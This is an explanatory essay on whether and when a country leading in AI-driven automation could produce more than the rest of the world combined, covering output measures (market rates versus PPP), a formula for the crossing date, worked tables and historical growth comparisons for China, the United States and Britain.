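# When could one country's economy outgrow the rest of the world combined?

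## The question and the quantities needed to answer it

A country outgrows the rest of the world when it produces more than all other countries combined. The United States has the largest economy at market exchange rates, and it produces about a quarter of world output. Countries' shares of world output usually change slowly, because the growth rates of large economies seldom differ by more than a few percentage points a year. Advanced AI could make those differences much larger, and several researchers have asked what would happen if it sped up growth in one country first.

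Tom Davidson posed the question in its present form in his essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, August 2025). He asked whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow everyone else without acting aggressively or breaking international norms. He left aside whether rivals would use force to stop it. His answer, which he called speculative, was that the United States or China probably could, provided it made a concerted effort to keep others from copying its technology.

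Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already made a looser forecast in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that once robots automate labour, growth might reach tens of percent a year, and within at most a decade the output of the leading countries would "trounce those behind". Davidson's test is stricter because it requires one country to produce more than all the others combined. If one country produced 30% of world output and ten others produced 7% each, the leader would produce more than four times as much as any other country but still less than half of the total.

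Below, "the leader" means the country or bloc that automates its economy first, and "the followers" means all other economies combined.

### Why full automation matters

Full automation means that machines do all the work production requires, including making more machines. Today a country can turn its output into factories, tools and roads, but it cannot add workers the same way, because the size of the workforce depends on births, ageing and migration. A firm that keeps buying machines for the same number of workers gets less from each extra machine, because it runs out of people to operate them.

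An equation that economists often use makes the point precisely. Tobias Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, models two competing economic blocs and gives each the production function

Y = K^α (X·L)^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and machines, X is the level of technology, L is labour, and α is capital's share of output. Suppose α is one third, a common textbook value. If a country doubles its capital and keeps the same workforce and technology, its output rises by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 26%. If it doubles capital and labour together, its output doubles.

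A country with human workers can add quickly to its capital, K, but not to its labour, L. In Sytsma's model, L is the sum of human labour and AI labour, and AI is a perfect substitute for people. A country can then add to L by building chips and robots, just as it adds to K by building factories. More output buys more labour, which produces more output, so the size of the human workforce no longer limits growth.

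Sytsma and Davidson both note that their conclusions depend heavily on the premise. Sytsma treats perfect substitution as a limiting case that overstates what current AI can do, but he finds that one bloc could still pull away under weaker substitution. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

Even if the premise holds and the loop makes an economy grow fast, that economy won't necessarily grow faster than others. If every country automated at the same time and pace, output would soar, but each country's share might stay the same. To outgrow the rest of the world combined, a country must therefore grow faster than the rest, and a few definitions show how much faster.

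### Share, odds and growth rates

The leader's share, s, is its output divided by world output. Its odds are its output divided by everyone else's, which equals s/(1−s). A country with 20% of world output has odds of 0.25, and one with 80% has odds of 4. The crossing is the moment when the leader's share passes 50%, which is also when its odds pass 1.

Odds are easier to work with than shares because growth multiplies them. If the leader's output doubles and the followers' output stays the same, the odds double, whatever they were before. The change in the leader's share depends on its starting value, so the same doubling raises a 20% share to 33% and an 80% share to 89%.

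Growth rates here are continuously compounded, so growth builds on itself at every instant instead of once a year. An economy growing at rate g multiplies its output by e^(gt) over t years and doubles in ln(2)/g years, or roughly 0.69/g. At 2.3% a year it doubles in 30 years, and at 13.9% it doubles in five. The growth differential, d, is the leader's growth rate minus the followers', in percentage points a year.

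Growth is exponential when the percentage rate stays constant, so that each doubling takes as long as the last. Countries have grown roughly this way in recent history, doubling about every 30 years. Davidson gives the example of the United States and the United Kingdom, whose economies differ in size by a factor of about eight. If both double, the American economy goes from 8 units to 16 and the British from 1 to 2, so the ratio is still eight, as it would be after ten doublings.

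Now suppose these two countries make up the whole world and Britain automates first. British output doubles every five years, while American output still doubles every 30.

| | Start | Year 18 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British output | 1 | 12.1 | 64 |
| American output | 8 | 12.1 | 16 |
| Britain's share | 11% | 50% | 80% |
| Britain's odds | 0.125 | 1 | 4 |

Over 30 years Britain's economy doubles six times and the American economy doubles once. Britain gains five doublings on the United States, so its odds rise by a factor of 2^5, or 32. Starting from odds of one eighth, Britain needs to gain only three doublings to draw level, which it does by year 18. Growth changes Britain's share only through the difference between the two countries' growth rates. If the American economy had also doubled every five years, it would have reached 512 units by year 30 against Britain's 64, and Britain's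 share would still be 11%.

The same calculation works in percentage points. Britain's growth differential is 13.9 minus 2.3, or about 11.6 points a year. Adding up the differential over the years it lasts gives the accumulated differential, which equals the change in the natural logarithm of the odds. This is because the logarithm of the odds is the logarithm of the leader's output minus the logarithm of the followers' output, and each of these logarithms rises every year by that side's growth rate. Britain's accumulated differential over 18 years is about 2.08, which is the natural logarithm of eight.

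Growth is superexponential when its percentage rate rises over time, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Davidson expects full automation to produce this kind of growth. He argues that it would widen an existing lead even between countries on the same growth path, because the country further along would always be growing faster. As in the example, the ratio changes because the two growth rates differ at any given moment.

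### Why half of world output

A country that produces more than half of world output is larger than any coalition that could form against it. Forethought's essay makes this argument through trade. Countries that trade heavily with one another behave in some respects like a single economy, so if larger economies grow faster, the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of each country in it. Suppose the United States produces 25% of world output when every country gains access to the same AI. If it tries to grow without trading with the others, the countries that produce the remaining 75% can trade among themselves and outgrow it.

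Once the leading country produces more than half of world output, it could stop trading with everyone else and remain the larger economy. Having that option strengthens its bargaining position even if it keeps trading, because it can refuse any deal that would erode its lead. Negotiators call such a fallback a BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement.

The strength of the fallback depends on how much output each side would lose if trade broke down. No country makes everything that modern production needs, and the supply chain for advanced chips runs through many countries. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A leader with 60 units against 40 would then have 20 against 13.3, and its share would still be 60%. But its share stays the same only if both sides lose the same proportion of their output. If the leader's output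 fell to a third while the followers' fell only to a half, both sides would have 20 units and the leader would lose its majority. A country with barely more than half of world output is therefore in a weaker position than its share suggests, especially if it depends on foreign suppliers for something it cannot quickly make itself.

A bloc of countries could also outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson notes that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output. But he also raises the objection that if 51 out of 100 equally wealthy people could band together and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresee this might prefer that no group form at all. Davidson doubts that this worry would stop a bloc with a strong common ideology, and he points out that a single country is safer because its government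 can prevent half of its economy from breaking away. The objection has more force for a loose alliance, and the combined output of its members may overstate what they could do together.

An economy doesn't change abruptly when its share of world output goes from 49% to 51%, and other researchers use other thresholds. Sytsma looks for conditions under which a gap keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance, and he uses a hundredfold gap in income to classify the severe cases. The advantage of the 50% threshold is that it requires only a comparison of sizes, without modeling what the followers might do next.

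### Economic size and power

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other advantages large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Davidson's interest in the question comes from this concept. Davidson proposed that a country might gain such an advantage through economic growth alone.

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote to Davidson to dispute this, and Davidson posted their exchange in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is already 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either country. The United States accounts for about 94% of the combined American and Russian economies, far more than half. Before nuclear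 weapons, a state's ability to resist coercion depended heavily on its economy, because a richer and more populous state could field a larger and better force. A state that can answer any attack with a devastating nuclear strike no longer depends on its economy in this way.

Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, explained the reasoning at more length in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, an interview recorded in November 2025 for the podcast of the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy said that the "balance of nerves" between nuclear powers matters more than the balance of power, meaning that the side that cares more about an issue, and will accept a higher risk of escalation over it, tends to prevail. Deterrence still leaves room for pressure and even war, but it limits how far coercion can go,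 since a threat to a nuclear state's territory or to its regime's survival could bring retaliation.

The outcome then depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Lalwani described three ways to eliminate it. An attacker could destroy the whole arsenal at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to make retaliation ineffective. Destroying the arsenal requires near-perfect success, because one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, and a single submarine that escapes can be enough to deny the attacker any meaningful victory.

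Davidson conceded that his essay should have dealt with this objection, and he made two replies. The first was that, in the very long run, if the leading country settled space, states confined to parts of the Earth would hold a tiny fraction of all resources, though he granted that this is not quite what Bostrom's definition describes. The second, which he called more speculative, addressed the objection directly. He argued that a country with so large an economic advantage would also gain a large technological one, which at some point would probably let it remove its rivals' ability to strike back.

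The two sides are closer than they first appear. Lalwani conceded in the interview that a very rapid advance in AI "could really change the calculus". Govind Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough lead could upset the balance that has restrained the great powers since the late 1950s. In a commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib imagine a country with advanced AI sending out millions of autonomous combat drones, and ask what would happen if states without that AI could still destroy the planet. In each case the outcome depends on whether new technology can defeat nuclear forces. A country could develop such technology years after its economy passed half of world output, or while it was still well below half.

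The United States has no such technological lead over Russia today, so Winter-Levy's figures do not rule out Davidson's second reply. But they do show that the ratio of two nuclear states' output is a poor guide to what one can make the other do. A calculation of when a country would outgrow the world measures economic size, so it does not predict when that country would dominate the world.

### The inputs

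The calculation starts with the leader's share of world output, which depends on how one measures output. It also requires the difference that automation creates between the leader's growth rate and the followers', the number of years that difference lasts, and any widening as growth accelerates. The next quantity is spillovers, meaning any effect of the leader's growth on the followers' growth. One can describe their speed by a lag, the number of years between the leader's boost and the same boost for followers, or by a catch-up speed, the fraction of the remaining technology gap that followers close each year. Trade, prices and cross-border investment enter last because they affect both what each side produces and how much that output counts in the totals.

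## Choosing and measuring the starting share

The United States produces about 26% of world output at market exchange rates, with China second. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries, the US share is less than 15% and China's is larger. An estimate of when either country would pass half of world output therefore depends on the choice of measure as well as the assumed growth rate.

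The usual measure of output is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) maintains data on 197 economies, and its *Statistical Appendix* (2026) lists their shares of world GDP at purchasing power parity (PPP), which values the same goods at the same prices everywhere. *The World in Purchasing Power Parity* (Sanyal, Arora and Sharma, 2026), a working paper from the Indian prime minister's economic advisory council, uses IMF data to estimate shares of world saving and investment. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a chart based on IMF forecasts from October 2026, puts GDP at market exchange rates at $32.64 trillion for the United States and $21.55 trillion for China, out of a world total just over $128 trillion.

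| Share of world total | Year | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP at market exchange rates | 2026 (forecast) | 25.5% | 16.8% |
| GDP at PPP | 2025 | 14.6% | 19.6% |
| Investment at PPP | 2025 | 12.1% | almost 30% |
| Saving at PPP | 2025 | under 10% | 32% |
| Exports of goods and services | 2025 | 9.9% | 11.7% |
| Population | 2025 | 4.3% | 17.5% |

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts 2025 world output at $118.2 trillion at market exchange rates, which makes the American share 26.0%. The worked examples use rounded market-rate shares of 26% for the United States and 17% for China, and PPP shares of 14.6% and 19.6% respectively.

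These shares will probably not change much before automation begins, if it begins soon. Sanyal and colleagues report IMF projections that put China at 20.4% and the United States at 13.9% of world GDP at PPP in 2030. The ratio of China's GDP to the rest of the world's would rise by about 1% a year, and the ratio for the United States would fall at about the same rate.

### Two ways to convert currencies

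To add up the output of countries with different currencies, statisticians have to convert it all into a single currency. The simplest way is to use the market exchange rate, the price at which people trade one currency for another. This works well for goods that cross borders, because their prices in different countries tend to stay close together. It works badly for haircuts, housing and restaurant meals, which cost much less in countries with lower wages and can't be shipped to where they cost more.

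Suppose two countries each produce 10 machines and 100 haircuts a year. A machine costs $100 in both, while a haircut costs $30 in the richer country and $10 in the poorer one. At market exchange rates the richer country's output is worth $4,000 and the poorer country's $2,000, although they produce exactly the same things.

PPP removes this difference. The IMF defines the PPP exchange rate as the rate at which a given amount of money, once converted, buys the same volume of goods and services in both countries. The rates come from the International Comparison Program, which compares prices across countries. Statisticians express the converted output in international dollars, each of which buys what a dollar buys in the United States. In the example, both countries would each produce 4,000 international dollars of output.

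American GDP in 2025 was $30.8 trillion both at market exchange rates and at purchasing power parity (PPP). All other countries combined produced $87.4 trillion at market exchange rates but $179.6 trillion at PPP. Switching to PPP therefore roughly halves the American odds, the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's, from 0.35 to 0.17.

China's economy is larger than America's at purchasing power parity (PPP) but smaller at market exchange rates, because Chinese prices are lower. China's GDP at PPP was $41.2 trillion in 2025, 34% more than America's. At market rates, China's 17% share of world GDP was about $20 trillion, roughly a third less than America's GDP. The difference between China's two figures means that its prices are on average about half of American prices.

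In general, a country's share at market exchange rates equals its share at PPP multiplied by its price level and divided by the world's:

market-rate share = PPP share × (p / p_world)

Here p is the country's GDP at market exchange rates divided by its GDP at PPP. It is 1 for the United States, about 0.49 for China and 0.56 for the world. China's price level is close to the world average, so its share changes only from 17% at market rates to 19.6% at PPP. The choice of measure matters far more for the United States. Its odds would have to rise 2.8-fold to reach 1 from its market-rate share of 26%, but 5.8-fold from its PPP share of 14.6%, which is one extra doubling of American output relative to everyone else's.

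### Buying abroad and producing at home

Market exchange rates better measure what a country can buy from others. A leader that needs Chilean copper or Dutch chip-making equipment has to pay the world price, and low rents at home don't make them cheaper. This matters most early in an automated expansion, while the leader still depends on foreign suppliers.

Exchange rates can distort this measure because they move for reasons that have little to do with production. If the dollar fell by 10% against every other currency, the American share would drop from 26% to 24% even if American output had not fallen. The IMF does not try to predict such movements. Its April 2026 projections assume that advanced economies' inflation-adjusted exchange rates will stay at their average for February and March that year.

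PPP is better for comparing the volume of goods and services that two economies produce, and so the resources each could redirect at home. An engineer in Shenzhen who earns half as much as one in Texas may do just as much work. If a country builds robots with its own materials and workers, the cost at local prices limits how many it can build.

However, a PPP rate averages prices across the whole economy, including goods and services that an automated expansion doesn't need. China's PPP share counts its haircuts and restaurant meals at American prices, which raises the total without adding any capacity to build machines. The price data also become outdated. Sanyal and colleagues note that the IMF series extrapolates from benchmarks for 2017 to 2021, so the shares for 2025 rest partly on an estimate of how relative prices have changed since then. If automation made some goods far cheaper within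 a few years, old benchmarks would become much less reliable, and the shares would shift with prices.

GDP on either measure counts production where it happens, regardless of who owns the factory, as Davidson pointed out in the comments on Forethought's essay. If American companies built advanced factories in Germany, the factories' output would count as German GDP, and the German government could tax it. A measure based on ownership would credit the profits to the United States.

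### Investment and manufacturing

A country that automates has to turn its output into machines, and some countries already invest a much larger share of their output than others. China accounts for almost 30% of world investment at PPP and the United States for 12.1%. Relative to the size of its economy, China invests about 1.8 times as much as the United States.

Sanyal and colleagues describe their investment shares as an approximation. They multiplied each country's GDP at PPP by the percentage of its GDP that goes to investment, which assumes that the price gap between countries is the same for investment goods as for the whole economy. That assumption is probably wrong, because many machines sell on world markets at similar prices. Doubling the value of Chinese machinery to adjust for prices therefore overstates how much of it there is. Even under the harshest correction, which values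 both countries' investment at market exchange rates, China invests about a fifth more than the United States.

The starting share can be based on investment because investment measures the flow of new capital, which an automated economy would need to increase. But most capital is not equipment for making more capital, and investment includes apartment blocks, roads and the replacement of worn-out buildings. Investment also reflects how much a country chooses to save, which can change quickly. If robots could build more robots at a high return, Americans might consume less and invest far more than they do today. A low share of investment is therefore a weaker limit than a shortage of factories or skills.

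A country's share of the world's capital stock changes more slowly than its share of yearly investment, because each year's investment adds only a small amount to what earlier years built. Davidson estimated the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion by multiplying a world GDP of roughly $100 trillion by four. The same ratio would give about $470 trillion for 2025 output.

Manufacturing value added is a more relevant measure when machines build machines. It is the value of factories' output minus the cost of the materials, parts and services they buy. A country with a large share of it already has suppliers, tools and engineers it could use to make robots. Davidson thought China might be especially likely to pass half of world output if building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, required "a massive industrial buildout".

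The worked examples assume that China produces 30% of the world's manufacturing value added, so its odds in manufacturing would have to rise 2.3-fold to reach 1. They would have to rise 2.7-fold if the true share were 27%, and twofold if it were 33%.

A large share of industry could raise a country's share of total output even if its industry grew no faster than anyone else's. Suppose the world produces 100 units of output, 20 of them in industry. China produces 6 of the industrial units and 11 of the other 80, so it has 30% of industry and 17% of the total. Then automation multiplies industrial output tenfold everywhere, while the rest of the economy stays the same size. China now produces 71 units out of 280, or 25%. If industry grew a hundredfold, China's share would reach 29%, close to its 30% share of industry.

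The example holds prices fixed, but in practice a tenfold increase in industrial output would make industrial goods cheaper relative to everything else. It still shows why, if automation makes only one sector grow fast, a country's share of that sector is a better starting point than its share of the whole economy. The argument for using manufacturing alone is weaker if every sector is fully automated.

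Manufacturing also includes biscuits, shirts and medicines. A country could have a large share of it and still lack the precision tools or chips that an automated factory needs. Some of the most valuable work, such as designing a chip, may count as a service when a different company makes the chip.

### Physical measures and computing capacity

Physical quantities avoid the problem of prices, since a kilowatt-hour is the same in every country. They are most useful for identifying a limit that GDP would not show, but they are a poor measure of the whole economy.

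Electricity generation is the strongest candidate for measuring the starting share, because nearly every machine in an automated economy would need electricity, including the computers that run AI. A country that generates a lot of power, and can add more quickly, can run more machines. But total generation includes power for heating and cooling homes, and it doesn't measure how much a factory makes with each kilowatt-hour. Comparisons of generating capacity can be even more misleading, because a nuclear plant produces far more electricity over a year than a solar farm of the same rated capacity.

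Steel output is a reasonable measure of the capacity to put up buildings and make heavy machinery, but a poor one for chip-making, which depends on extreme precision and uses little steel relative to the value of its products. Steel output can also be high because a country is building many apartments, and a tonne of ordinary construction bar counts the same as a tonne of specialised alloy.

The number of industrial robots in use shows how far a country's factories have automated, but a simple arm that moves boxes counts the same as a far more capable machine. A country that imports all its robots may also have highly automated factories and still be unable to make more robots on its own. For machines that build machines, the output of robot makers and their suppliers matters more than the number of robots in use. One year's installations are a flow and the robots in operation are a stock,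 so the two figures are not directly comparable.

The number of AI systems a country can run depends on its computing capacity. Its share of world computing capacity is therefore a natural estimate of its starting share of AI workers, just as its share of world population was once a rough estimate of its share of human workers.

But how much work a chip can do also depends on the software. If a leader had 30% of the world's chips and its models did ten times as much useful work per chip as everyone else's, its odds in AI labour would be 4.3 and its share 81%. The software gap could be so large that the share of physical chips would hardly matter. For a scenario in which AI rapidly improves its own software, Davidson guessed that a six-month lead might be worth a factor of about a million in effective computing power, meaning the number of chips adjusted for how efficiently the software uses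 them.

AI labour also can't produce everything by itself. As Davidson argued, it would be most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and, until robots replace it, human manual labour, and most of these are outside the United States. A country with most of the world's chips and few factories could do most of the world's research while producing a much smaller share of its goods. The location of chips also complicates the measurement, since a company can own a data centre in one country and sell its services in another.

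None of these measures is quite what the theory requires. In the comments on Forethought's essay, a reader proposed counting output "weighted towards usefulness-for-future-growth", and Davidson used a similar standard for physical capital, valuing it by how useful it would be to the new economy. By that standard, a machine-tool factory might count for far more than a hotel of the same price. But nobody knows the weights, because they depend on which inputs turn out to be scarce after automation. Anyone who chose them in advance could arrive at almost any starting share.

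It makes more sense to run the calculation on several measures and see whether the answer changes. GDP should remain the main measure when the question is whether one country produces more than the rest of the world combined, because it is the only one of these measures that covers all production.

### Adding up a bloc

A bloc's starting share is the sum of its members' shares, and its odds are calculated from that total. Adding the members' separate odds understates the bloc's odds, because each member's odds include the other members in the rest of the world. At PPP, the United States has 14.6% of world output and the euro area has 11.4%, so together they have 26% and odds of 0.35. Their separate odds, 0.17 and 0.13, add up to only 0.30.

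Davidson uses the rough shares in the second column below to claim that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. The last column gives PPP shares for 2025, from Sanyal and colleagues for Australia and from the IMF for the rest.

| Member | Davidson's figure | Share at PPP, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 14.6% |
| European Union | 15% | 11.4% (euro area only) |
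| Japan | 4% | 3.3% |
| United Kingdom | 3% | 2.2% |
| Canada | 2% | 1.3% |
| Australia | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Total | 50.5% | 33.8% |

Davidson's figures are close to shares at market exchange rates. Replacing his 25% for the United States with the 2025 figure of 26.0% would raise the bloc's total from 50.5% to 51.5%, and adding South Korea and Taiwan, which he left out, would raise it further. But at 50.5% the bloc produces only 1.02 times as much as the rest of the world, so a 2% fall in its currencies against the others would erase its majority.

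At PPP, which compares the volume of output, the bloc produces about a third of the world total. Adding European Union members outside the euro area, such as Poland and Sweden, would raise that a little, but no plausible list of allies would bring it to half. The 43 economies that the IMF classes as advanced, which include South Korea and Taiwan, together produce 39.4% of world output at PPP. The claim that the United States and its allies have already passed half is therefore true at market exchange rates but not at PPP.

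A bloc around China would need almost every developing country to join before it had a majority of world output at PPP, and even then it would have less than half at market exchange rates. China and Russia together have 23% of world output at PPP. The 154 economies that the IMF calls emerging or developing have 60.1%, or 51.9% without India.

Published groups of countries often overlap, so it is easy to count a member twice. The seven largest advanced economies have 28.3% of world output at PPP and the euro area has 11.4%, but Germany, France and Italy belong to both. Together the two groups have 32.8%, not the 39.7% obtained by adding their shares.

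### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to mix market exchange rates with PPP. Forethought's essay gives the United States about 25% of world output, which fits market exchange rates, and China about 20%, which fits PPP. Davidson then multiplied each country's odds by eight, a factor he took from Britain's rise during the industrial revolution, and got about 72% for the United States and two thirds for China. Using market exchange rates for both would give the United States 74% and China 62%, while using PPP for both would give 58% and 66%. Both countries pass half in every case, but the United States leads at market exchange rates and China leads at PPP.

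A projection can accidentally combine a starting share based on one measure of GDP with growth rates based on another. When the IMF calculates the growth of a group of countries, it normally weights each member by its GDP at PPP, which gives China and India more influence than they would have at market exchange rates. America's 26% share is measured at market exchange rates, so subtracting a PPP-weighted growth rate for the other countries from America's growth rate would mix the two measures. The IMF also publishes a world growth rate based on market exchange rates, which was 2.9% in 2025.

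Growth in dollar totals can't be used in place of either rate. World output in current dollars rose 5.9%, from $111.6 trillion in 2024 to $118.2 trillion in 2025, but that increase reflects inflation and changes in exchange rates as well as real growth. Dollar totals can still be used to calculate a country's share of world output, as long as both figures are from the same year.

Another error is to count gross output, the full value of everything a country's businesses sell, instead of value added. Suppose country B makes $80 worth of phone parts and sells them to country A, which assembles them into phones worth $100. Gross output is $100 in A and $80 in B, so A appears to have 56% of the total. But A added only $20 to the value of the parts, so its share of value added is 20%, well below the half needed for a crossing. Export figures have the same flaw because they include the value of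 imported parts. The export shares of 9.9% and 11.7% therefore can't be used as shares of production.

A country can dominate the market for one product and still have a small share of world output. ASML, a Dutch company that makes machines for printing advanced chips, has what Davidson described as a strong monopoly, but the Netherlands produces 0.7% of world output at PPP. Control of a product that others can't replace gives a country bargaining power, and losing access to that product could slow a leading economy's growth for years. This effect belongs in the growth rate rather than the starting share, because ASML's monopoly doesn't raise the Dutch share of world output above 0.7%.

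## Calculating the crossing date and testing the formula on history

A country that starts with 26% of world output and grows five percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world will produce half of the world total in about 21 years. The formula for calculating this uses only the starting share and the difference in growth rates.

Let A be the leader's output today and B the followers' combined output, and let a and b be their continuously compounded growth rates. After t years the leader produces A·e^(at) and the followers produce B·e^(bt). Dividing the leader's output by the followers' gives the odds:

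odds after t years = (A/B) · e^((a−b)t)

Here A/B is today's odds, s/(1−s), and a−b is the growth differential, d. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

ln(odds after t years) = ln(s/(1−s)) + d·t

The logarithm of the odds therefore rises by d every year. At the crossing the odds are 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. Setting the left side to zero and solving for t gives the crossing time, T:

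T = ln((1−s)/s) / d

The numerator is the total growth differential the leader must accumulate, and it depends only on the leader's starting share. For a 26% share, it is ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. If the leader grows five percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world, d is 0.05 and the crossing takes 1.05/0.05, or about 21 years.

### Crossing times

The table applies the formula to the five working shares, with the crossing times in years.

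| Starting share | Accumulated differential needed | 2 points | 5 points | 16 points | 70 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, market rates (26%) | 1.05 | 52 | 21 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| China, market rates (17%) | 1.59 | 79 | 32 | 9.9 | 2.3 |
| United States, PPP (14.6%) | 1.77 | 88 | 35 | 11.0 | 2.5 |
| China, PPP (19.6%) | 1.41 | 71 | 28 | 8.8 | 2.0 |
| China, manufacturing (30%) | 0.85 | 42 | 17 | 5.3 | 1.2 |

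A growth differential of two percentage points is ordinary. A leader would have a differential of roughly 70 points if its output doubled every year while the followers' output hardly grew. Davidson's essay for Forethought puts the doubling time of physical capital at about one year once AI can do all human work.

The crossing time is inversely proportional to the growth differential, so doubling the differential halves the wait. The starting share has a weaker effect because it enters the formula through a logarithm. Switching the American share from PPP to market exchange rates brings the crossing forward by 36 years at a two-point differential, but by only one year at 70 points. The choice of measure therefore hardly affects the date if growth is fast enough and the differential lasts.

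A leader that passes half of world output is still far from producing all of it. At 90% of world output the odds are 9, and the logarithm of 9 is 2.2, so going from 50% to 90% takes a further accumulated differential of 2.2. Going from 50% to 99% takes 4.6. With a growth differential of five points a year, a leader that started at 26% would need 21 years to reach half, another 44 to reach 90%, and 48 more to reach 99%.

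The share follows an S-shaped curve, even though the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line. Each year the share rises by about d·s·(1−s). With a five-point differential, a 26% share grows by nearly one percentage point a year, a 50% share by 1.25 points and a 90% share by less than half a point. A country's share can therefore rise faster and faster while its growth differential stays the same, or even falls.

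### Converting published growth rates

Published growth rates usually compare one year's output with the previous year's, while the formula needs continuously compounded rates. The continuous rate is the natural logarithm of 1 plus the annual rate. Annual growth of 18% converts to ln(1.18), or 16.6%, and annual growth of 2% converts to 1.98%. The difference between the continuous rates is 14.6 percentage points, while the difference between the annual rates is 16. If the faster-growing economy starts with 26% of world output, the crossing takes 7.2 years, rather than the 6.5 years calculated from the annual rates.

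The error gets worse as growth speeds up. An economy that doubles every year grows 100% on the annual measure but only 69.3% on the continuous one. If the followers grow 2% a year, subtracting annual rates gives a differential of 98 percentage points, and a leader with 26% of the world economy would seem to need 1.1 years to outgrow the rest of the world. The correct differential is 67 points, and the crossing takes 1.6 years.

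Another easy mistake is to compare the leader's growth with the world's instead of the followers'. This understates the differential, d, because world growth includes the leader's growth. The leader's growth minus world growth equals (1−s)·d, so d is that gap divided by (1−s). A leader with 26% of world output that outgrows the world by 3.7 points is outgrowing the followers by five points. At a 50% share, the differential is twice the gap with the world.

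### When the differential changes

In practice, growth rates change from year to year, so the leader crosses when the yearly differentials add up to ln((1−s)/s). The differential is negative in years when the followers grow faster.

A small growth differential that lasts can therefore take a country past half of world output when a large one that ends early would not. Suppose countries A and B, in separate scenarios, each start with 26% of world output. Country A outgrows everyone else by 30 percentage points a year for three years, and then the others match its growth rate. Its accumulated differential is 0.9, and its share stops at 46%. Country B outgrows everyone else by three percentage points a year for 40 years. Its accumulated differential is 1.2, and its share reaches 54%.

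When the other countries match country A's growth, its share stops rising but does not fall. To recover their old share, they would have to grow faster than country A until the differences in growth added up to 0.9. A temporary head start can therefore have lasting effects on relative size.

The rule also gives the differential needed to reach half of the world total within a limited time. To get there in five years, the United States would need an average differential of 21 points a year starting from its market-rate share, or 35 points from its PPP share. China would need 28 points from its PPP share, or 17 from its share of manufacturing. A 25-point differential lasting five years would therefore take the United States past half at market exchange rates but not at PPP.

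### Three historical rises

Historical data show how large differences in growth rates have been, how long they lasted, and how projections based on them would have turned out. The data can't prove the formula wrong, because the formula only converts growth rates into shares.

For China, Sanyal and colleagues give IMF estimates at PPP. For the United States and Britain, the best-known long series is in the economic historian Angus Maddison's *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003), which estimates output in international dollars at 1990 prices. The table's differentials for these two countries use Maddison's unrounded output.

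| Country and period | Share at start | Share at end | Accumulated differential | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1992–2000 | 4.0% | 6.7% | 0.54 | 6.8 |
| China, 2000–2010 | 6.7% | 12.7% | 0.71 | 7.1 |
| China, 2010–2020 | 12.7% | 18.5% | 0.44 | 4.4 |
| China, 2020–2025 | 18.5% | 19.6% | 0.07 | 1.4 |
| China, 2025–2030 (projected) | 19.6% | 20.4% | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| United States, 1820–1870 | 1.8% | 8.8% | 1.66 | 3.3 |
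| United States, 1870–1913 | 8.8% | 18.9% | 0.88 | 2.0 |
| United States, 1913–1950 | 18.9% | 27.3% | 0.48 | 1.3 |
| United States, 1950–1973 | 27.3% | 22.1% | −0.28 | −1.2 |
| Britain, 1700–1820 | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| Britain, 1820–1870 | 5.2% | 9.0% | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| Britain, 1870–1913 | 9.0% | 8.2% | −0.10 | −0.2 |

From 1992 to 2025 China's odds rose almost sixfold, from 0.042 to 0.244. That is an accumulated differential of 1.77, or about 5.4 points a year for 33 years. The United States would need the same differential to go from its current PPP share of 14.6% to half of world output. A rise as large as China's would be just enough, if a country starting from that share could repeat it.

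China needs another 1.41 to get from its current PPP share to half of world output. At its average pace since 1992, it would pass half around 2051. The IMF projection implies a growth differential of one point a year, and at that pace it would take about 140 years. The slowdown was probably less sudden than it looks in the table, because the pandemic cut 2020 output more in the rest of the world than in China. The differential averaged 3.4 points over the whole period from 2010 to 2025.

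The American rise was slower than China's but larger in total. From 1820 to 1950 the United States accumulated a differential of 3.02, or 2.3 points a year for 130 years, which would be enough to take a country from 14.6% of world output to 78%. Britain accumulated only 1.20 in the 170 years to 1870, an average of 0.7 points a year. The industrial revolution made Britain a much larger part of the world economy mainly because a small differential lasted for generations.

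The American figures also show that a country's share of world output can rise faster even as its growth differential falls. Crafts and Venables (2003), in *Globalization in History*, write that North America's share rose fastest between the Civil War and the Great Depression. Measured in percentage points, that fits Maddison's data, in which the US share rose seven points from 1820 to 1870 and ten from 1870 to 1913. But the US growth differential was larger in the earlier period.

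### How far to trust the old figures

These estimates get rougher the further back they go. Maddison warned that the evidence before 1820 is weaker and includes more conjecture. Stephen Broadberry (2021), in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, writes that Maddison's data before 1870 contain a lot of "guesstimation", and criticises economists who use them to test theories without considering how fragile they are. Since Maddison's work, historians have rebuilt national accounts for several countries from sources such as tax returns, farm accounts and customs records.

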